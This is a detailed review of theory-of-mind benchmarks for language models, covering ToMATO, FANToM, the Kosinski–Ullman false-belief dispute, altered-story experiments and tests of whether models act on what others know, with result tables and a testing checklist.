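To build the false-belief set, Shinoda and colleagues compared the two characters' thoughts at each turn. Three annotators and GPT-4o mini judged whether the second character had understood the first one's state of mind. A question was included only if GPT-4o mini and a majority of the annotators both saw at least a partial misunderstanding. The set has 806 questions, 162 of them about knowledge.

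Shinoda and colleagues also tested whether hiding information causes the misunderstandings. They generated conversations in which each copy could see the other's thoughts, its goal and personality, or all of these, and then counted the false beliefs. The figures are percentages of the cases judged.

| Hidden from the other copy | False beliefs, judged by people | False beliefs, judged by GPT-4o mini |
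|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30.5 | 39.0 |
| Thoughts only | 32.0 | 40.4 |
| Goal and personality only | 32.0 | 46.0 |
| Thoughts, goal and personality | 51.0 | 46.6 |

Hiding everything raised the frequency of misunderstandings from 30.5% to 51.0% in the human judgements, while hiding only one kind of information made almost no difference. GPT-4o mini's judgements showed a smaller increase, nearly all of it from hiding the goal and personality. People judged 200 cases in each condition and GPT-4o mini judged 3,000. Both sets of judgements support the idea that private information produces misunderstandings, but they differ on which information matters.

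The first row is surprising because people saw a misunderstanding in nearly a third of cases, even though the copy could read its partner's thoughts. Llama-3-70B may have failed to use the thoughts it could read, or the judges may have counted small differences in wording as partial misunderstandings. Requiring both kinds of judge to agree should remove some doubtful cases, but some of the 806 false beliefs are probably minor.

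The false-belief questions also offer different wrong answers from the Sally-Anne task. In that task, a child can wrongly point to the box, where the marble really is. In the phone call, the wrong options are all things Nina thought at other times, and none of them is what Omar actually knows. A model that answers wrongly may therefore have confused two moments in the call, rather than confusing Nina's belief with the facts.

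### Results in early 2025

Shinoda and colleagues tested nine models. Llama-3.1-70B scored highest, at 77.9%, and GPT-4o mini scored 73.5%. People averaged 87.3%. Guessing would score 25%, and a program that picks the option sharing the most words with the question scored 36.8%.

The gap between people and models is slightly larger than these averages show. The human figure is an average of fifteen scores, five of them for false beliefs, which gives extra weight to the hardest questions. The models' figures average only the first-order and second-order scores. Calculated the same way, the human average would be 90.3%.

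The table gives scores in percent for first-order questions and for false beliefs.

| | People, first-order | Llama-3.1-70B, first-order | GPT-4o mini, first-order | People, false beliefs | Llama-3.1-70B, false beliefs | GPT-4o mini, false beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | 87.5 | 82.1 | 76.3 | 84.4 | 62.8 | 60.2 |
| Intention | 96.9 | 85.6 | 80.1 | 78.1 | 53.6 | 47.4 |
| Desire | 93.8 | 88.7 | 81.9 | 78.1 | 75.9 | 71.8 |
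| Emotion | 93.8 | 82.2 | 77.2 | 71.9 | 69.1 | 72.0 |
| Knowledge | 96.9 | 74.8 | 73.3 | 93.8 | 63.6 | 58.6 |

On first-order questions, both models did best on desires and worst on knowledge. Children also understand desires before beliefs. Unlike the models, people did as well on knowledge as on anything else.

The most relevant result for writing is on false beliefs about knowledge, where a character is wrong about what the other person knows. GPT-4o mini scored 58.6% on these questions, only 12 points above the word-matching program, while people scored 93.8%. A writer who makes Nina's mistake leaves out the new date because she assumes her reader already knows it, and an assistant checking her message would have to notice that assumption.

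GPT-4o mini matched people on false beliefs about emotions, mainly because people found these questions hard. Each human score comes from only 32 questions, so the true human score for emotions could be about 15 points higher or lower. The 35-point gap on knowledge is too large to be explained by the small number of questions.

The false-belief questions are part of the second-order set, so they lower the second-order average. *Let's Put Ourselves in Sally's Shoes* (Shinoda, Hojo and colleagues, 2026), a paper about a prompt that improves ToMATO scores, separates them from the questions where the character is right about the other person. GPT-4o mini scored 73.7% on knowledge questions when the character was right and 58.6% when the character was wrong. Its score on intentions fell from 70.7% to 47.8%, and its score on emotions stayed at 71.7%. GPT-4o mini can often report a character's mistaken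 belief about what another person feels, but it has more trouble with mistaken beliefs about what the other person knows or plans.

### Personality

The instructions describe each character as high or low on each of the "big five" traits from psychology: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. ToMATO includes 15 of the 32 possible combinations. The model being tested has to handle the effect of these traits on how the characters talk.

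On first-order questions, GPT-4o mini did slightly worse with characters who were disagreeable (76.3%, against 79.3% for agreeable ones), unconscientious (75.5% against 78.7%), introverted (76.5% against 78.8%) or neurotic (75.5% against 78.1%). Shinoda and colleagues suggest that extraverts may be easier to read because they express their emotions more. On second-order questions, the gap between neurotic and emotionally stable characters grew to 8 points (63.0% against 71.0%).

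Neuroticism may not be the cause, because every neurotic character in ToMATO is also unconscientious. The instructions also worked less well for conscientiousness than for the other four traits. When people compared 15 pairs of conversations that differed only in conscientiousness, they picked out the more conscientious character in 60% of pairs, compared with 73% to 87% for the other traits. The results don't show which trait causes the difficulty, but they are a reason to test a writing assistant on curt and anxious correspondents as well as friendly ones.

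### Newer models

Later models have scored a little above 80%. Gong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, compared reasoning models with ordinary ones from the same developers. These are the ToMATO results, in percent:

| Developer | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o, 82.2 | o3, 81.7; o4-mini, 79.2 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3, 78.2 | DeepSeek-R1, 74.9 |
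| Alibaba, larger model | Qwen3-32B, 73.2 | Qwen3-32B, 71.4 |
| Alibaba, smaller model | Qwen3-8B, 70.5 | Qwen3-8B, 64.8 |

The version that reasoned scored lower in every comparison, although the difference between GPT-4o and o3 is tiny. Changing o3's reasoning effort made almost no difference. On FANToM, by contrast, step-by-step reasoning greatly improved GPT-4o's score. A model can work out who heard a fact by checking who was there, but it has no similar way to check whether Liam is worried or annoyed. Gong and colleagues argue that long reasoning about minds can therefore lead a model away from a correct first impression.

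The test settings may also be partly responsible. Gong and colleagues limited output to 2,048 tokens (pieces of words) wherever a model allowed it, so a model that reasons at length could reach the limit before answering. When they stopped Qwen3-32B's reasoning at 1,000 tokens and made it answer, its score rose from 71.4% to 72.8%, close to its score without reasoning. Both explanations predict this improvement.

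In October 2026, Chung and colleagues tested models on 1,396 ToMATO questions. GPT-5.6-Luna, at low reasoning effort, scored 81.9%. Jev-1.13 scored highest, at 83.6%. It doesn't write text, but chooses between given options and attaches a probability to each. The study did not include the strongest models of late 2026.

Their results also show how much a score can depend on the set-up. GPT-3.5 scored 81.6%, almost the same as Luna, but only 55.8% when Shinoda and colleagues tested it. The sample of questions can't fully explain the difference, because GPT-4o mini's score hardly changed (75.1%, against 73.5% in the original paper). The two papers also used different prompts and possibly different versions of GPT-3.5. Anyone comparing models on ToMATO should use the same questions and prompt for all of them.

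Across all knowledge questions, Luna scored 81.0% and GPT-4o 80.7% in separate tests, compared with about 92% for people in the original paper. Neither newer paper reports scores on false beliefs separately, so it's unclear whether models have improved at noticing mistakes like Nina's.

### How far to trust the answer key

The correct answer to a ToMATO question is the thought Llama-3-70B wrote for a character after "I feel" or "I know", not something a real person felt or knew. The model wrote the thought first and had instructions to base the character's next words on it, so the conversation should contain some trace of it. Annotators agreed with the marked answer in most cases.

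The prompt can still produce thoughts that a person wouldn't have. A copy given "I think that she feels" to continue has to write about the other person's feelings, even when somebody in that situation would be thinking about the price of a sofa. The instructions also call for a different thought every time, which may make moods change faster than they would in a real conversation.

Some questions seem to have more than one good answer. In an example from the benchmark, Ethan's restaurant is struggling, and his friend Liam tells him he needs a plan and offers to look at his finances. Ethan says he appreciates it but doesn't want to be a burden. The question is how Ethan thinks Liam feels. The answer marked correct is a mix of concern and annoyance that Ethan didn't come to him sooner. Another option, that Liam is determined, serious and taking charge, fits the conversation about as well.

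Other questions are easier than they look. Earlier in the same conversation, Liam asks Ethan what is really going on, and the model must say how Liam feels. Two of the options are that he is relieved that Ethan is finally opening up and that he is amused by Ethan's joke. Ethan has not yet opened up or made a joke, so a model can rule out both options by following the order of events, without considering Liam's feelings.

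Gong and colleagues tested how much models depend on the answer options by showing the options only after the models had reasoned about the question. This helped on HI-TOM, where the answer is the location of an object, but not on ToMATO. There, the models often reached an answer that was not among the four options, though not necessarily a bad one. A writer has no list of options, so a good ToMATO score may overstate how well a model would work out a reader's state of mind unaided.

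ToMATO's knowledge questions can also count a hope or a prediction as knowledge. In ordinary English, a person who knows something is right about it and has had some way of finding it out, but Llama-3-70B could continue "I know" with "that he'll agree in the end". FANToM's knowledge questions depend on who heard a fact, while ToMATO's depend on what a character would put after "I know". The two scores therefore shouldn't be averaged, and FANToM is the better test of whether a model can tell what Omar missed.

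Llama models may also have an advantage on text that a Llama model wrote, and Shinoda and colleagues say it is unfair to compare them with other models. The advantage can't determine the ranking alone, since Llama-3-8B scored only 47.5%, while Gemma-2-9B, a Google model of similar size, scored 75.4%. But Llama-3.1-70B leads GPT-4o mini by only 4 points, which is too little to show that it understands people better.

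Training on similar material can also raise a score without a general improvement. Shinoda and colleagues generated 7,000 more questions by the same method and fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on them. Its score rose from 50.3% to 74.6% on scenarios of the kinds it had trained on, and from 44.8% to 67.9% on other kinds. Its score on Social IQa, a different test of social reasoning, fell from 63.9% to 46.7%. The fine-tuned model evidently learned something specific to the way Llama-3-70B writes thoughts, even though ToMATO has relatively few words that give away the right option.

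### What later benchmarks add

ToMATO tests mental states at one moment in one conversation, but a reader's knowledge and mood change between messages. *Towards Dynamic Theory of Mind* (2025) introduced DynToM, which has 78,100 questions about 1,100 sequences, each following two characters through five connected scenes. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) gives an example of DynToM's harder questions, in which a model must work out how a character's belief changed between the second and fourth scenes. The ten models in the original study, including GPT-4o, did far worse than people on average and had particular difficulty with questions about changes.

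*Dynamic Theory of Mind as a Temporal Memory Problem* (2026) tests whether models can identify what a character believed at an earlier turn, after the belief has changed. About a third of the 5,794 questions in its dataset, DToM-Track, are of this kind. A model writing to Omar after he has read a correction needs to track what he believes now, but to explain why he loaded the addresses on Wednesday, it also needs to track what he believed at the time.

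People also understand someone better after knowing them for a long time. CharToM-QA (Zhou and colleagues, 2025) has 1,035 questions about characters in classic novels. People answered far more accurately when they had read the novel than when they had not. Models did worse than people who had read the novels, even though the novels were in the models' training data. CharToM-QA is closer to writing for a colleague than FANToM's conversations between strangers are.

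*CogToM* (2026) covers a wider range of abilities, with 46 types of task and more than 8,000 questions in two languages. When Chung and colleagues ran 2,154 of the questions on GPT-5.6-Luna, it scored 81.5% overall. It scored 94.5% on goals, desires and intentions and 90.9% on emotions, but 66.0% on who has access to which information. An overall score can therefore hide a weakness in the ability that matters most when deciding what to tell a reader.

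*OmniToM* (2026) tests whether a model has the understanding of people's minds that its answers should be based on. The model has to label statements about what each person believes along seven dimensions, and the benchmark scores each dimension separately. In the phone call, the relevant statements would be that Omar expects the survey to go out on Thursday and that Nina thinks he knows it won't. A model given both statements could tell Nina to mention the new date before she hangs up.

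## Checking that a score reflects reasoning about minds

A model can do well on a theory-of-mind benchmark without working out what anybody knows. It may have seen similar questions in training, or the wording of the options may reveal the answer. It can also lose points for a sensible answer when the answer key is debatable. Anyone relying on a score can check for these problems, and for whether the human score reported with it is based on enough answers to support a comparison.

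### The dispute over familiar tests

Psychologists have published false-belief stories since 1983, so language models' training data probably includes many of them. In early 2023, *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* (Kosinski, 2023) started a dispute over whether models that pass false-belief tests are reasoning about minds. Kosinski gave several models 40 false-belief tasks. A version of GPT-3 from 2020 solved about 40% of them, and one from January 2022 solved 70%, about as many as six-year-olds do.

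Some of the tasks were versions of the Sally-Anne story. In others, a container had the wrong label. For example, Sam finds a bag that is full of popcorn but labeled "chocolate". She can't see inside, and she reads the label. GPT-3.5 had to continue the sentence "She believes that the bag is full of", and it gave the correct answer, "chocolate", a probability of 99%.

Within weeks, *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) altered two stories, Sam's and one in which John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark then moves the cat to a box. Each story was changed in four ways that made the usual answer wrong, but GPT-3.5 still gave that answer every time.

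| Alteration | Wrong answer | Probability GPT-3.5 gave it |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 98% |
| A friend whom Sam believes has told her it holds popcorn | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 87% |
| The cat's containers are transparent | John thinks the cat is where he left it | 94% |
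| The cat is on the containers, not in them | John thinks the cat is where he left it | 97% |
| Mark has phoned John to say he will move the cat | John thinks the cat is where he left it | 97% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | Mark thinks the cat is where John left it | 99% |

The last error is the hardest to justify, because Mark moved the cat himself. Ullman suggested that GPT-3.5 might have learned from Sally-Anne stories that people look for things in the wrong place.

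Ullman argued that such failures should count for more than a high average score. If a machine gets a hundred products such as 3 × 7 right but fails completely on 213 × 261, we shouldn't conclude that it is 99% of the way to multiplying, because a machine that had learned the method would not have failed. The argument works only if the altered story requires no ability other than the one being tested, and Ullman conceded that the error about the cat on the box might come from poor understanding of the scene.

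The failures also depended on small details of the prompt. Ullman first reported another failure when GPT-3.5 had to continue "She loves eating" after the story about the transparent bag, but later traced it to an extra space between two sentences. Without the space, GPT-3.5 favoured popcorn, the right answer.

Kosinski replied that Ullman had altered only two of the 40 tasks, as quoted in *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025). He also made his own test much stricter. In the revised study, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (Kosinski, 2023), each false-belief story comes with three true-belief versions. In a story about Sam and a mislabeled bag, for example, the true-belief versions have Sam look inside the bag, give the bag a correct label, or have a cousin tell her what it holds. Each of the four stories also has a reversed version,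 with popcorn and chocolate swapped, and the model completes two sentences about each of these eight versions. It solves a task only if all 16 completions are right, which would happen once in 65,536 tries if each had a 50% chance of being right.

Under this rule, GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, again about as many as six-year-olds do. A November 2022 version of GPT-3 solved only 20%, although an older version had solved 70% under the original rule.

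The controls answer part of Ullman's criticism, because a model that expects everyone to be mistaken now fails. But Kosinski's version of the transparent bag is easier than Ullman's. In Kosinski's story, Sam opens the bag and looks inside, so the model doesn't have to infer that she can see the popcorn. In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) acknowledged the controls but asked for further ones to rule out other explanations, such as learned associations.

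Two stories are too few to show how common such failures are. *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (Shapira, Levy and colleagues, 2024) therefore applied Ullman's alterations throughout Kosinski's original set and added true-belief stories, for a total of 183 questions. GPT-4 answered 75% correctly, but it got every question right for only 57% of the stories. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 32% and 25% on these two measures.

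Shapira and colleagues also found that GPT-4 scored 87% on Kosinski's stories about moved objects but 52% on a similar set that sometimes left out or repeated information, even without second-order questions. They concluded that the models relied on shallow cues, like Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language. The scores show that GPT-4's ability was unreliable, but not that it had only shallow cues, since it did far better than it would have by always giving the most common answer.

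### Comparing models with people

Ullman assumed that his alterations wouldn't trouble anyone with a theory of mind. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, tested this by giving similar alterations to 757 people as well as to the models. The GPT models did poorly, as in earlier studies, but people also failed on half of the alterations. So when a model fails an altered story, testers can't conclude that it differs from people until people have tried the same story.

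In the rest of the study, which had 1,907 human participants in all, GPT-4 matched or beat people on false beliefs, hints, irony and the Strange Stories. It did worse only on faux pas, where someone says something hurtful without realising it. In one story, Jill has just put up new curtains, and her friend Lisa calls them horrible and says she hopes Jill will replace them. The test question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new. The correct answer is no, but GPT-4's usual answer was that the story didn't give enough information.

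Strachan and colleagues then asked whether it was more likely that Lisa knew or that she didn't, and GPT-4 got every question right. It could work out what Lisa knew, but had failed earlier because it didn't commit to an answer. A tester who sees a low score should therefore read the answers, since "I can't tell" and "yes, she knew" are different mistakes.

LLaMA2-70B, an openly available Meta model, had the opposite problem. It beat people on the faux pas test, though it did worse than GPT-4 on the other tests where the two differed. In the original faux pas test, the correct answer is always that the speaker didn't know, so a model can get full marks by always assuming ignorance. Strachan and colleagues wrote new stories in which the speaker's words suggested ignorance, knowledge or neither. LLaMA2-70B's answers didn't differ between the stories that suggested knowledge and those that suggested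 neither, whereas people's and GPT-4's did. FANToM's control questions about facts that everyone heard also help detect models that always assume ignorance.

A high score on a familiar test can also give a false impression of overall ability. On *ToMBench* (2024), a benchmark built from eight psychological tasks, a version of GPT-4 beat people on the false-belief task, but the GPT-4 models scored about 11 points below people overall.

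### Reasoning models on altered stories

Most of the models in this dispute are now several years old. In January 2026, de Haan and colleagues tested newer ones, including GPT-5. All of them passed first-order Sally-Anne stories. Ullman's stories are online and may have entered training data, so de Haan and colleagues wrote new ones on the same principles. They report results for seven of the eight alterations, with one story and two questions for each. The table shows the percentage of available marks earned.

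| | Five other alterations | Transparent containers | Object on, not in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, reasoning | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok-3-mini | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 85 | 50 | 0 |
| Claude, no reasoning | 70 | 0 | 0 |

The version of Claude without reasoning said that a man who had put toys in a box and labelled it "nike shoes" would believe it held shoes. When asked why, it corrected itself, which earned half marks. De Haan and colleagues take this as a sign that the model could solve the problem, but not reliably. This fits their view that reasoning mainly improves consistency, but with so few stories, the gap between the two versions of Claude is only suggestive.

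Every model failed the story in which Adu leaves a flower on a chest and Lin moves it to the top of a suitcase while Adu is out. The answer marked correct is that Adu will look on the suitcase when he comes back into the room. Claude answered "the chest" and, in its reasoning, called the story a classic false-belief task. It seems to have recognised a familiar plot and overlooked that the flower was in plain view.

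But the answer key is open to question. In Ullman's story about the cat on the box, John looks around the room when he returns. De Haan and colleagues left that sentence out, so a reader could reasonably say that Adu will go to the chest first. The researchers didn't test the story on people, so it isn't clear how many would agree with the key.

### Knowledge of the physical world

de Haan and colleagues suggest that these two alterations are hard because the reader has to picture the room. A person who imagines a flower on top of a suitcase sees at once that Adu will notice it, whereas a language model has to reach that conclusion through words. If they are right, such failures show poor knowledge of the physical world rather than poor reasoning about minds.

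Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, tested where models' reasoning fails. In a typical story, Anna finds a transparent container of ice cream labelled "jam". She reads the label and is delighted, and the model must say whether she loves eating ice cream or jam. Pi and colleagues added a few words at a time to the stories, with each addition supplying one step that the model might be missing. They used 14 stories and ran each version 20 times. Guessing would score 50%.

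| What the story adds | GPT-4 correct |
|---|---|
| Nothing except that the container is transparent | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside it | 20% |
| Anna looks at the container | 40% |
| She looks at it and recognises what the label says | 27% |
| She looks at it and visualises what is inside | 56% |
| She looks at it and recognises what is inside | 90% |

Keller and Eisenmann cite this experiment as evidence that many of the errors come from a limited model of the world, since a language model has never seen a transparent bag. The results support them only in part. Telling GPT-4 that anyone can see inside the container didn't help at all, so the meaning of "transparent" probably wasn't the problem. GPT-4 failed to infer that Anna would look at the visible object and would then know what it was. Pi and colleagues argue that these inferences are part of theory of mind, and conclude that the models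 do more than match patterns but reason less robustly than people.

The sentence that helped most also nearly states the answer, because anyone who recognises ice cream knows that it is ice cream. The experiment therefore doesn't show that GPT-4 can reason well about beliefs when given a proper description of the scene.

A tester can separate these causes by asking separately whether Anna can see into the container, whether she knows what is in it, and what she loves eating. A model that gets the first question wrong has misunderstood the scene. If it gets only the second wrong, it has failed to connect seeing with knowing. A model writing to Omar might make the same mistake, registering that he has opened the new schedule but still writing as if he didn't know the new date.

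Asking related questions also shows whether a model's answers are consistent. Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, found that GPT-4o came close to human judgements on a simple task but failed a logically equivalent one. Its predictions of what people would do were also often inconsistent with its inferences about their mental states. A tester could ask in one session what Omar will do if he expects the survey on Thursday, and in another what he must believe if he loads the addresses on Wednesday.

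### Words that give the answer away

In a multiple-choice test, certain words may appear more often in correct options than in wrong ones. A model that has learned this can score well without understanding the story. Shinoda and colleagues measured the problem by counting, for each word, how often the options containing it were correct. If a word appears in n options and a share p of those options are correct, then

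z = (p − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n),

where p₀ is the share expected by chance, 25% for a question with four options. The test flags a word if z is at least 1.96 or at most −1.96. For instance, if "worried" appears in 100 options of four-option questions, about 25 of them should be correct. The test flags the word if 34 or more are correct, or 16 or fewer.

It flagged 1.16% of the distinct words in ToMATO, 3.34% in Social IQa, 4.49% in FANToM and 6.04% in ToMBench. Shinoda and colleagues, who built ToMATO, present this as evidence that their benchmark is the hardest to solve with shortcuts.

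The figures for FANToM and ToMBench are less alarming than the ranking suggests. With a threshold of 1.96, the test would flag about 5% of common words even if no word helped predict the answer. Rare words lower the share of flagged words because a word that appears only once can't reach the threshold. The share therefore depends partly on how varied the vocabulary is, and it doesn't measure how many questions a model could answer using a shortcut.

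ToMATO's figure is low largely because it uses the same character's other thoughts as wrong options. Before any filtering, each thought is a correct option once and a wrong option about three times on average, so close to the expected 25% of a word's appearances are in correct options. This is a strength that builders of other benchmarks could copy.

The test also misses shortcuts that depend on meaning, such as always choosing the less informed belief in FANToM. Counting would flag at most a few words, such as "not" and "know", which would barely change a percentage of the whole vocabulary. A tester can find such shortcuts by giving the model the questions and options without the conversation. The model should then do no better than guessing, and any higher score shows how much the wording reveals the answer.

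### When the answer key is arguable

In one FANToM conversation, Collin explains his family's New Year's Eve tradition while Elena is there, and then Elena leaves. Later Nina comes in and says she is back, and Collin greets her as Elena. The question is what Collin thinks Nina knows about the tradition. According to the answer key, he thinks she doesn't know about it, because she wasn't there when he explained it. In the 2026 rerun, a model lost the point for answering that Collin seems to have mistaken Nina for Elena and so thinks she does know.

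Both answers depend on who heard what. The key is correct if Collin knows he is talking to Nina, because he will then remember that she was absent. The model's answer is correct if he mistakes her for Elena, who was present. The name in the question adds to the confusion, because Collin may well believe that someone called Nina has never heard of the tradition and that the woman in front of him has. The mix-up of names is probably a slip by the model that wrote the conversation, but a reader who takes the text as it stands has good reason to prefer the rejected answer.

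On an item like this, the benchmark measures whether a model agrees with its builders about who Collin thinks was present, so a wrong answer doesn't show that the model lost track of anyone's beliefs. A tester can check by asking the model who Collin thinks has just come in. If it answers "Elena", it has reasoned consistently. If it answers "Nina" but still says that Collin expects her to know about the tradition, it has made the familiar error about latecomers.

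One such question can also make a model fail a whole set, because the All score requires every answer to be right. Nobody has published a count of the FANToM sets with this problem, so the highest score a careful reader could get is unknown. ToMATO has a similar problem in its questions about feelings, where two options can fit a conversation equally well.

Two people should therefore answer a sample of the questions without seeing the answer key. The sample should include questions the model got right as well as ones it got wrong, because rechecking only the wrong answers can raise the score but can't remove any points the model got by matching errors in the key.

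### How firm the human score is

FANToM's human All score of 87.5% means that people got 28 of 32 question sets right. A different 32 sets could easily have produced another figure. A common way to express this uncertainty is the Wilson 95% interval, which runs between

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where p is the score, n is the number of sets and z is 1.96. For the human score, the interval is 72% to 95%. GPT-5.5 scored 67.4% on 174 sets in the 2026 rerun, and its interval is 60% to 74%.

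The intervals overlap slightly, but chance alone would not easily produce the difference. Fisher's exact test, which compares two proportions directly, gives a p-value of 0.02 for people's 28 of 32 sets against GPT-5.5's 117 of 174 (117 is the whole number closest to the published score). If people and GPT-5.5 were equally good, a difference at least this unlikely would occur about one time in fifty. The 95% interval for the gap runs from about 3 to 31 points, so GPT-5.5 could be nearly level with people or far behind them.

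Even these intervals are too narrow, because the calculation treats the sets as independent. FANToM has more than three sets per conversation on average, and eleven volunteers answered the 32 human sets. Someone who misreads a conversation or is careless will probably get several related questions wrong.

The calculation also doesn't account for differences between the two tests. People answered fewer questions per set, and their score applies to the short inputs, while the rerun also used full conversations. Both differences make the models look worse. The rerun's questions about facts that everyone had heard probably make the models look better, and its new marker could have moved the scores either way. The statistical test shows that the two scores probably differ by more than chance, but not how much of the difference comes from ability.

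A fair comparison would give people and models the same sets and questions, and mark their answers the same way. It would also need more human answers, because an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point gap below a human score of 87.5% requires about 220 independent sets in each group. ToMATO's overall human score of 87.3% is more precise, with an interval of 84% to 90%, because it comes from 480 questions. However, its scores for single mental states come from only 32 questions each.

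### A short checklist

1. Change one detail so that the correct answer changes, and see whether the model's answer changes too. Give the altered stories to people as well.
2. Include stories in which the character does know the fact, and report them separately.
3. Ask what the character saw or heard before asking what the character believes, and read the wrong answers.
4. Run the questions and options without the story. The score should be close to guessing.
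5. Have two people answer a sample of the model's hits and misses without seeing the key.
6. Use the same sets, questions and marking for everyone being compared, and print the number of sets and an interval beside each score.

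## Testing whether models act on what others know

Asking a model what Omar believes can't show whether it will use the answer when it writes to him. To test that, researchers must have the model predict what someone will do, judge what they did, or choose its own action.

### The argument that question-based benchmarks are broken

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that most theory-of-mind benchmarks for language models are broken because they test only literal theory of mind, the ability to predict what someone else will do. The benchmarks copy tests designed for people. If a person can say that Sally will look in the basket, we assume they will also use this knowledge when they deal with Sally, so asking is a reasonable substitute for watching what they do. Riemer and colleagues think this assumption fails for language models, which often reason inconsistently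 from one question to the next. They want benchmarks to also test functional theory of mind, the ability to act on such predictions, by having the model choose its own actions while interacting with a partner.

Their main experiment is a game of rock, paper, scissors against an opponent that plays the same move in all 100 rounds. A player who notices that the opponent always plays rock should switch to paper and keep winning. Riemer and colleagues measured play by regret, the average number of points per round that a player gives up by not making the best move:

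regret per round = (1/T) Σ (r*ₜ − rₜ),

where T is the number of rounds, r*ₜ is the reward for the best move in round t, and rₜ is the reward the player got. A win is worth 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1, so a perfect player has a regret of 0 and a player who moves at random has a regret of about 1.

The models also predicted the opponent's next move in a separate prompt. From these predictions, Riemer and colleagues calculated the regret each model would have had if it had always played the best reply to its own prediction. The last row shows a simple learning program with no language model.

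| | Correct predictions | Regret if it had followed its predictions | Actual regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 96.8% | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled, 32B | 63.7% | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.04 | 0.08 |

Llama-2-70B, a Meta model from 2023, almost always predicted the opponent's move correctly but played little better than at random. The distilled DeepSeek model played almost perfectly, though its predictions were often wrong. Riemer and colleagues conclude that neither ability implies the other. The DeepSeek model's skill was also narrow, since its regret rose to 0.91 against a tit-for-tat opponent, whose moves depend on what the other player does.

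Part of the gap for the older models arises because they made their predictions by continuing a record of past moves. After thirty rounds of "rock", the most likely next word is "rock", regardless of what one believes about the opponent. When Riemer and colleagues instead asked Mixtral a direct question about the next move, its accuracy fell to 59.6%. When it reasoned step by step first, accuracy fell to 33.5%, no better than guessing, and the model played better than it could have by acting on those predictions.

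A model can also play badly for reasons unrelated to its opponent, so a bad score for acting doesn't prove that it ignored what it knew about the other player. Riemer and colleagues told a newer model, Llama-3-70B, which move was coming in each round, and its regret was still 0.24. Without being told, it had a regret of 0.21 when it reasoned step by step. A player who knows that rock is coming and doesn't play paper has either failed to work out the winning move or lost track of a long prompt, and Riemer and colleagues favour the second explanation.

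They also discuss two objections. One is that random play is the best strategy in game theory because no opponent can exploit it. They reply that random play misses easy wins against an opponent who always plays rock, and that real people rarely play perfectly. The other is that literal theory of mind is enough when a model only advises and a person decides. They accept this for some uses. Literal theory of mind would be enough for a tool that lists what Omar missed, but not for one that writes to him.

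*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) gave models the same problems both as questions and as actions. In the action version, models moved characters and objects between rooms to reach a goal, such as making one character believe that another is in the break room when she isn't. In the Sally-Anne story, to give Sally a false belief, a model would have to send her out before moving the marble. In the question version, the model read a story in which the goal had been reached and answered a question about each part of it. The results below are for the 440 tasks that involved a false belief, calculated from the paper's counts.

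| | Answered every question correctly | Reached the goal by acting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76.8% | 79.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.7% | 47.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 80.9% | 36.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.1% | 33.6% |

GPT-5 acted on what others knew about as well as it answered questions about it, and it was the only model that did better than the human participants. So a language model doesn't have to have a gap between answering and acting. But the question scores didn't predict which model would avoid the gap, since Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest question score of the four models and acted worst.

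Even for GPT-5, answering the questions correctly was only a weak predictor of success on the matching task. It reached the goal in 82% of the tasks whose questions it had answered correctly and in 73% of the others. Riemer and colleagues therefore seem right that testers need to measure both, though "broken" is too strong a word for benchmarks that measure only one.

### Predicting and judging what someone does

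A model that knows what Omar believes still has to work out what he will do before it writes to him. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, tests this step. It has three questions for each of 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one story, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary takes the can from a supermarket shelf to the cashier.

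| Question | Correct answer | What the model has to use |
|---|---|---|
| Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould? | No | Nobody can see into a closed can |
| Will she pay for the chips or report the mould? | Pay | She doesn't know about the mould |
| She paid. Was that reasonable? | Yes | She had no reason not to pay |

The stories avoid words such as "sees" and "notices", so the model has to infer that the can is opaque. Language models wrote 3,600 stories in ten kinds of setting, including second-hand sales, locked phones and health products. Gu and colleagues kept only the stories that all three crowdworkers accepted on every point. They then tested 21 models, seven of which appear below. Guessing would score 50% on each question.

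| | Aware? | What next? | Reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 97.8% | 58.2% | 10.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1 | 98.6% | 58.8% | 32.5% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |

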